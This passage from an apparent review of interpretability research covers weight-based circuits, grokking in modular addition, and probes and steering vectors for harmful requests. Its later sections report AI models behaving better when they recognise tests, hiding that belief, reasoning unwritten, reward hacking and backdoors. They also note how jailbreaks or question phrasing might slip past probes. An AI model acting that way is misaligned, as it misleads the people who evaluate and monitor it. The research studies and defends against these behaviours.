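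Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent of the 331 million virtual weights is about 50 million, far more than the model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped at least slightly on average. Keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4 per cent of the weights, or 8 million, though this estimate ignores the combined effect of removing many weights at once. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description of this model. Units such as parts of speech or languages might need fewer connections. They also expect interference between parameter components, since these also interact through the shared stream.

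A circuit read directly from large weights can therefore contain connections that never matter. A researcher needs text as well as weights to find out which connections matter, and the answer can depend on the text. For example, the same virtual weight would be helpful in a document that repeated "INutions" many times.

### Networks trained with few connections

One could instead train a network with few connections from the start. Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by keeping most weights at zero while training a model to predict Python code. They then looked for the smallest circuits that could perform simple tasks, such as choosing between two ways to continue a line. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model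 intact, performance on its task fell severely, so the model had no other good way to do the task.

At a given size, a model with fewer connections is less capable. Small circuits also don't guarantee a correct explanation. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the experiment and found circuits that were small and easy to interpret but could be unfaithful to what the model computes.

The results don't show that ordinary networks contain equally small circuits. A weight-sparse model is a different network from an ordinary one, just as the modernised InceptionV1 is different from the original, and training may have led it to a different solution. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives a direct reason for doubt, reporting that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time in sparse models but not in ordinary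 models, including Pythia-70m.

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. A run can then switch between sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. This shows that the two models hold similar information at corresponding depths, but not that the layers in between compute it in the same way. A stronger test would be to change one part of a sparse circuit, convert the change into the dense model's activations, and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. Success would show that the dense model uses the same variables. It would still be unclear whether the dense model also has a similarly small set of connections, since many different sets of weights can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

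### Whether the shortest description is the right one

Braun and colleagues justify their three requirements by the minimum description length principle, which is to prefer the shortest description that fits. For a given input, they count the bits needed to list the components in use:

the sum, over those components, of α × rank + log₂C.

Here C is the total number of components, so naming one takes log₂C bits, and α is the number of bits used to record the strength of each rank-one part.

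The toy network shows how much depends on α. Suppose each input has exactly one active feature, and all three are equally common. Splitting W into columns uses one component per input. Splitting it into rows uses one for the first feature and two for each of the others, an average of 1⅔. A third option is to leave W whole, as a single component of rank two.

| Division of W | Average length in bits | With α = 8 | With α = 1 |
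|---|---|---|---|
| Three columns | α + 1.58 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Two rows | 1.67 × (α + 1) | 15 | 3.3 |
| Left whole | 2α | 16 | 2 |

The columns give a shorter description than the rows for every α, so the rows are never the better choice, whatever precision we prefer. But whether to divide the matrix into columns or leave it whole depends on whether α is above 1.58, and nothing in the network determines α, which Braun and colleagues describe as a setting that controls the resolution. The answer also depends on the inputs. If two features were always active at once, the whole matrix would give a shorter description than the columns for every α.

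Using rank to measure complexity is also a choice. The same computation can count as more complex if a network spreads it over two layers instead of one, even though its effect is the same. The VPD researchers add that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is. Description length therefore depends partly on the analyst, who can check which components an input needs by deleting them but has to choose how much each one adds to the total.

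These studies do not refer to the units-of-selection debate, but the intervention test from that debate separates the same two issues. When an input has only the second feature, someone who divides W into rows correctly expects the output to change if one row is deleted, and someone who divides it into columns correctly expects no change if the first column is deleted. The two people disagree only if each also claims to have found parts that work separately, and then the experiment favours the columns. By contrast, merging two columns into one component changes no prediction as long as the merged description still records what each column does.

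Components and features can answer different questions, so researchers can use both. A direction in the activations can show that the model represents "princess" as female, and a subcomponent of the weights can show how that information affects the model's prediction of the next word. A list of either alone does not answer both questions.

Parameter components do well on one part of the independence test because they are pieces of the model's own weights and, with a small remainder, add up to those weights exactly. But the components alone do not show which of them matter on a new input. In VPD, a separate network supplies this information by reading the original model's activations at every layer, so the claim that a token needs about 205 subcomponents depends on first running the model that the subcomponents are meant to explain. Interference weights raise a similar difficulty for the proposal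 that true features should be recognisable from the weights without the full dataset. The weight from "IN" to "utions" looks like any other large weight until someone checks which words follow "IN".

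## Two circuits competing in a network that learns modular addition

The methods described so far divide a trained network into parts. Researchers have also followed the parts of a small network during training. Some parts grow while others shrink, which looks more like natural selection than anything in the earlier cases.

The network adds numbers modulo a prime p, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by p. For example, 55 + 71 = 13 when p = 113, because 126 is 13 more than 113 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but at first did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy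 on the other sums rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### Adding angles on a clock face

The trained network places numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock. On a clock, where p is 12, 8 + 6 gives 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

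The network stores a number at angle α as the coordinates (cos α, sin α) rather than as the angle itself, so 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0). The rotation formula that adds days on the weekday circle combines these into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. The first coordinate, for example, is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. The output layer then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbours score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

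With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five circles. The numbers from 0 to 112 go round them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and these counts are the network's key frequencies. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

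Most of the neurons (433 of 512) closely followed a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The network therefore relies on these five frequencies, and the rest of the output is mostly noise.

### Adding points instead of angles

Adding the angles requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do but ReLU neurons can't do easily. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers whose fixed attention could only average the two points before passing them to the neurons. These networks also learned modular addition, using a method Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm.

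For 8 + 6, the average of the points at 240 and 180 degrees lies at 210 degrees, slightly inside the circle. Doubling 210 gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, so the answer is again 2. Neurons can roughly double the angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the outputs for every input, a check that doesn't explain how the network does it.

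The average lies closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, which weakens the score. The following sums all equal 2 on a clock face.

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The average of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, but so is the average of 7 and 1, whose sum is 8. The network can't distinguish these sums with one circle, but it can with several, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. One pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with a single circle and 99.7 per cent with its three main circles.

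When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in this network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. As the clock algorithm predicts, accuracy on an isolated circle in a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the distance between the numbers. As the team moved from fixed to ordinary attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. But only 34 per cent of all their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so neither algorithm describes the majority.

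### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that these are different algorithms. They changed the unit of analysis to the group of all neurons with the same frequency, and studied these groups in hundreds of trained networks. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to a group would form a circle, with 1 + 1 and 10 + 4 at the same point. If attention had only averaged the points, the inputs would form a disc, with 10 + 4 at the centre.

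They found the disc in both kinds of network, including a trained "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. This is strong evidence against the claim that attention adds the angles before the neurons act, but it does not show that the two kinds of network work the same way throughout. The networks' scores still depend to different degrees on the distance between the numbers, so the networks may start from the same disc and process it differently.

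*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the networks share at a more abstract level. It compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus has no factors like 7 and 13, but each circle still narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle, and only the right answer is in every set.

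McCracken and colleagues compare clock and pizza to two versions of a search program that store their data differently. By this standard, clock and pizza are one algorithm. But explaining why a network fails on 10 + 4 when only one circle is left requires the more detailed description. The two accounts contradict each other only on particular steps, such as what attention passes to the neurons.

### Memorising first, generalising later

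Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums without using these frequencies. Over the next 8,000, predictions made from the key frequencies alone improved steadily, and removing those frequencies harmed performance on the training sums more and more. Accuracy on new sums stayed poor throughout this gradual change, then improved suddenly in a last phase as the memorised answers faded.

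Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training minimises

prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They propose that two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, can both answer the training sums, and that the penalty favours the one that needs smaller weights to give the right answer a certain lead.

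Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generalising circuit needs 70 units of squared weight for each point of lead. The memorising circuit has to store every training example, so suppose it needs 0.05 units per example for each point of lead.

| Training examples | Cost of a point by generalising | Cost of a point by memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 50 |
| 1,400 | 70 | 70 |
| 3,830 | 70 | 191.5 |

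With 3,830 examples, about as many as Nanda and colleagues used, getting one point of the lead from the generalising circuit instead of the memorising one lowers the penalty by about 120 units, without changing the lead on any training sum. Training can therefore keep improving the loss long after the network has learned all its examples. The network generalises late because the generalising circuit takes longer to learn. When Varma and colleagues simulated two ready-made solutions and made both learnable at the same speed, the delay disappeared.

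### Making a network unlearn

The theory predicts a critical dataset size, 1,400 in this example, below which memorising incurs the smaller penalty. Since α multiplies both penalties, changing it should not change the critical size.

Varma and colleagues first checked how large the weights in each circuit need to be. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on large sets of correct sums. For a given lead, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks did not. The weight size needed also varied considerably between random seeds.

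They then took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on only some of the same examples. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100 per cent to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and occurred at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. This is impressive evidence because networks usually forget when they train on new material, whereas these were trained only on examples they had already seen.

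Near the critical size, training might also end with both circuits contributing to the output. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, one of them at 83 per cent. This supports the theory less strongly, because it happened in only a few runs and the theory allows it but does not require it.

Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their theory. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias towards efficient circuits. That is plausible, but it leaves the theory without a measured cause of grokking in the cases that count against it.

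### Later challenges

Other factors influence the delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers can produce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the initial weights. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' explanation, because large initial weights slow down generalisation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) investigates whether the speeds of memorising and generalising predict the model size at which grokking begins. In such explanations, efficiency determines which circuit is stronger in the end, and speed determines how long that takes.

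*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) raises a more basic objection, based on transformers trained on a reasoning task. Models that had grokked followed the same reasoning paths as models that had not, so grokking seemed only to connect memorised facts to existing circuits. In other runs, accuracy rose late without any such circuit forming. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes grokking in modular addition as a change from rote memorisation to understanding a principle. That description fits a network that at first does not use its key frequencies, but a late rise in accuracy on another task is not evidence that one circuit has replaced another.

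### Growth without copying

Comparisons with evolution are not new here. One case study of modular addition has the title *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024). The simulation by Varma and colleagues shows how far the comparison goes. Each circuit has a strength w, which is the product of two weights, as when a signal passes through two layers. If both weights equal s, then w = s². Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as w increases. Gradient descent changes s at the rate g·s, so w changes at the rate

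2s × g·s = 2g·w.

A population in which births exceed deaths by 2g per member grows in the same way. With the same g, a circuit of strength 0.01 grows a hundred times more slowly than one of strength 1. The value of g also depends on the other circuit, because little error is left to remove once the network has memorised its examples. The fitness of the sickle-cell allele likewise depends on how common it is.

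But training copies nothing, so a circuit that doubles in strength is still one circuit. The circuit resembles an interactor, since its effect on the loss determines whether its weights grow, but nothing resembles a replicator. Selection here means only that training strengthens some parts of a network at the expense of others.

### Whether a shared fate defines a circuit

The simulation also assumes that there are exactly two circuits. In a real network, someone has to decide which weights belong to which circuit. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) treats this as the main problem. The essay began from the idea that circuits are "units of selection", some of which might even influence training so as to preserve themselves. While writing it, CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that this view takes for granted the hardest part, which is defining a circuit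 and its environment. The view's predictions change with those definitions, and the obvious ones seem inconsistent with one another.

The essay's tentative answer is to look for things that training selects together, rather than define circuits first and then ask how training selects them. It starts from the intuition that circuits "live together, die together". Biologists similarly give one fitness value to a person with two different alleles, because both alleles survive or die with that person.

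This standard works fairly well for a single frequency in the addition network. The frequency's coordinates are useless unless neurons combine them, and the neurons are useless unless the output layer reads them, so weakening any of these removes the training pressure that maintains the others. The standard works less well for the network's whole solution. Nanda and colleagues treat all five frequencies as one circuit, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat each frequency as a separate circuit. One could test this by weakening one frequency halfway through training. If the other four declined with it, they would all belong to one unit. If they grew to compensate, they would be separate units doing the same job.

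The memorising circuit may be thousands of small circuits rather than a single unit. One could test this by removing a single sum from the training set and continuing to train. If the network loses that answer and keeps the others, it can lose each memorised sum independently, and the small circuits are the better unit. The theory of Varma and colleagues would still hold, because it depends only on their total parameter norm.

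Parts that work together can also differ in whether they survive training. In the pizza network, each of the three main circles had a companion that worked best for numbers opposite each other on the main circle. By the end of training, the companions contributed little and got only 16.7 per cent of sums right by themselves. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early to correct the main circles' errors and that weight decay later reduced them. If so, a rule based on survival would separate parts that once worked together.

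Two unrelated mechanisms might also grow at the same time because each separately reduces the loss on the training data. Inferring from their growth alone that one helps the other would be the opposite mistake. To test whether they interact, one has to change one mechanism and see what happens to the other.

The algorithm also does not determine how many neurons the circuit includes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same periodic computation in circuits that ranged from a few neurons to nearly all of them. The size depended mainly on the learning rule, which determines how the learning signal is shared among neurons, and varied little between random seeds. One change to the learning rule, applied after grokking, redistributed the circuit's outgoing weights without reducing accuracy. A frequency is therefore a better unit than a fixed set of neurons for explaining how this network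 adds.

### Testing the competition account

Nanda, Varma and their colleagues do not use the three tests from biology, but the tests are useful for judging what their evidence supports. By the question test, the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms does not affect the theory of competition, because the dispute is about how the finished network adds, while the theory is about why training led to a network that adds at all. The theory requires a general solution that is more efficient than memorising, whichever algorithm that solution uses.

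The competition account passes the intervention test less easily than the ungrokking experiments suggest. Training can also be described without mentioning circuits, as a search for the network with the smallest weights that fits the data, and this description predicts the same critical dataset size. Better evidence for two coexisting mechanisms comes from the middle of training, when predictions from the key frequencies alone were improving while the full network still failed on new sums. Part of the network had begun to generalise, but the rest masked its effect.

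The account depends heavily on information from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could follow the key frequencies through training only because they had first found them in the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the network would generalise. Varma and colleagues also needed the known trigonometric functions to confirm which of their networks had generalised. To pass the independence test, someone would have to identify the growing circuit early in training and predict its success before seeing the finished network.

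## Detecting harmful text and steering a model

The earlier cases compare units by how well they explain a network. Many researchers also study a model's activations for practical reasons, such as detecting harmful requests or stopping the model from misbehaving. They can compare neurons, learned latents and other directions by how well each works for these tasks, without first agreeing on how the model works.

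### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect examples with the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and record the activation x that each example produces in some layer. They then fit a direction w and a constant b so that the score

w · x + b

is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The direction does not have to match any neuron or SAE latent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when an AI agent is collecting rewards by cheating.

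A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to the activation while the model runs, in order to change what it does:

x → x + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it.

A probe that detects harmful requests accurately can still work badly as a steering vector. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, where the first is the harmfulness of a request (0 or 1) plus its length, and the second is only the length.

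| Request | Activation | Score along (1, −1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Long, harmless | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Short, harmful | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Long, harmful | (4, 3) | 1 | 4 |

The direction (1, −1) is a perfect detector because it subtracts the length. The direction (1, 0), the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, ranks a long harmless request above a short harmful one. But (1, 0) works better for steering, because adding it to the activation of a short harmless request gives exactly the activation of a short harmful one. Adding (1, −1) instead gives an activation that no request produces, with a harmfulness of 2 and a length of −1.

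### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE latents make good probes. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to work well on unfamiliar requests, because it could fit fewer accidental patterns in the training examples.

The researchers trained probes on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. They also made some dangerous-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data.

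The measure of performance was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary linear probe on the full activation scored 1.0 on the training requests and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

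The SAE's output lacked some of the relevant information. Probes trained on the reconstructed activations scored only 0.0018 lower than ordinary probes on new requests of a familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar kinds. A drop of 0.048 from 0.999 means ranking about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

The SAEs did help to find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless requests included questions. They removed such differences in format before the final comparison, so the SAE contributed to some of the ordinary probe's success. However, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found similar flaws without SAEs. They also tried SAE probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods.

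These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to detect harmful intent, but weaker evidence that their latents are the wrong units for describing the model. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept or a few. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no small set of latents for it, though a probe could still combine hundreds of weak clues. Alternatively, the model may represent the concept and the SAE may have missed it.

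*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes the second explanation more plausible. Its SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the known features in artificial data. But in a different artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs recovered nearly all the features that had their own direction, so the share recovered depends heavily on how the data are built.

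### Steering with SAE latents

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for steering language models and for detecting concepts. A language model produces the examples by answering an instruction and including a given concept in its answer, without copying words from the concept's definition. Methods that need labelled examples can train on these answers.

Another model scores steering by giving each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that repeats the concept in gibberish therefore scores zero, as does a fluent answer that ignores the concept. The first can happen when the steering vector is too strong, and the second when it is too weak.

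Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights). SAE latents did much worse. They also did worse at detection, where the difference between average activations was among the best methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. *AxBench* relied on existing automatic descriptions of the latents. If a description is wrong, steering towards the described concept will fail even when the latent has a clear effect on something else. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to select and redescribe latents, steering with those latents worked almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small correction to the weights.

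The reply shows that the dictionary contained more useful directions than the first results suggested. It does not show that SAEs remove the need for labels, and avoiding labels is one of the main reasons for training them. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that latents may steer well even in dictionaries where many are active at once. Using only a few latents at a time makes a description easier to read, but it may not matter for steering.

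### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no dictionary and no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons in open-weight models for both detecting harmful text and steering. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the words that their output makes more likely.

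These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering. Neurons are therefore attractive when no labelled examples are available yet. A trained probe is probably the better detector when there are plenty of examples, as in the DeepMind experiment.

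A neuron also avoids the problem in the example with harmfulness and length, because it reads from the residual stream along some directions and writes along another. Its activation can serve as the detector and its output vector as the steering vector. In their first post, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to predict what adding the vector will do.

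The two researchers also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models for hidden behaviour that the fine-tuning had introduced. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the models had backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger). Others misbehaved widely after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the trained behaviour, and fine-tuning often seemed to reuse functions that neurons already had. This comparison would be harder with two separately trained SAEs, since even two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than half of their latents.

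Audits can also use units other than neurons. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and found that the differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. This method does not require dividing the activation into features. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used SAE latents to look for the causes of harmful answers. Earlier OpenAI work had started with the latents whose activity changed most after a problematic fine-tuning. Researchers had created or already noticed the problem in each of these models, so it remains unclear how well the methods would find an unexpected one.

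### Choosing whatever solves the problem

Results like these led some researchers to stop looking for the right unit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses a practical problem, defines a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning. It develops more complex methods only if those fail.

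Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The team did not need to know how the model recognises a test or whether the vector was one feature or several. But any large change to the activations can disturb a model, so such a result is convincing only if random vectors of the same length don't have the same effect.

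The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with few active latents. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now consider this a mistake, because nobody could say what a smaller reconstruction error would let people do. They learned more from failing at tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

Readability scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which nearly every latent stands for a particular pair of words, while a small, unreadable remainder reconstructs the activation alone. With 99,000 latents of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, 99 per cent of the dictionary would be readable. They therefore recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

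A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. It had long aimed to explain networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. People who read a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more problems, so monitoring activations is more urgent.

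Some of the new tools describe the whole activation instead of dividing it into parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which is important because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. Lindsey's team uses tools of this kind in its monitors but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

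### Why success on a task may not last

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh warns that a model putting activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Yogesh also argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a score. The warning is justified, but researchers don't have to choose between these goals, because they can use a score to find out that an explanation is wrong, as the DeepMind team did when its expectation about sparse probes failed.

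*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, makes the related criticism that the more researchers optimise a task that stands in for a goal, the more likely it is that better results on the task won't mean progress towards the goal. For example, because of the question marks in the DeepMind data, a probe could have separated the two original collections partly by detecting questions, so a high score would have been weak evidence that it could detect harm. Testing on unfamiliar requests reduces this risk, but only for the kinds of request that researchers think to include.

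A method that works for detection may also fail at steering. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for probes that detect backdoored models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. One plausible explanation is that the probe picks up a sign that the backdoor is active, while the behaviour depends on something else. The study also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

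A commenter on the DeepMind post worried more broadly that researchers who pick only problems with a foreseeable use will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible. This concern is a reason for some people to keep looking for mechanisms, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues do not say that everyone should stop. But it is not evidence that any particular unit, such as the SAE latent, will lead to those discoveries.

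### Different jobs, different units

The question test removes much of the apparent conflict between the results in these disputes. A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about harmful intent, and successful steering shows that adding a vector changes what the model does. An explanation has to identify which information the model normally uses and how. In the two-coordinate example, (1, −1) is right for detection and (1, 0) is right for steering, so neither direction has to be chosen as the real unit. An explanation would also have to identify what later layers read.

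The same applies to neurons. Shone and Dunlap found in their first post that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. One neuron may therefore help explain how the model recalls a fact, even if changing that neuron alone would not make the model get the fact wrong.

Real disagreement remains when researchers use success at one task as evidence about another. For example, a vector can steer a model well even if the model doesn't normally compute with that direction, as the patches through dormant pathways showed. Which unit best detects harmful requests is also a factual question, but the answer depends on the requests and the number of labelled examples available.

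Detecting harmful text can require an explanation of how the detector works when the inputs are new. A probe that catches every known jailbreak may still miss one that nobody has tried. If researchers found that the probe relied partly on the absence of question marks, they could predict that a harmful request phrased as a question might get past it.
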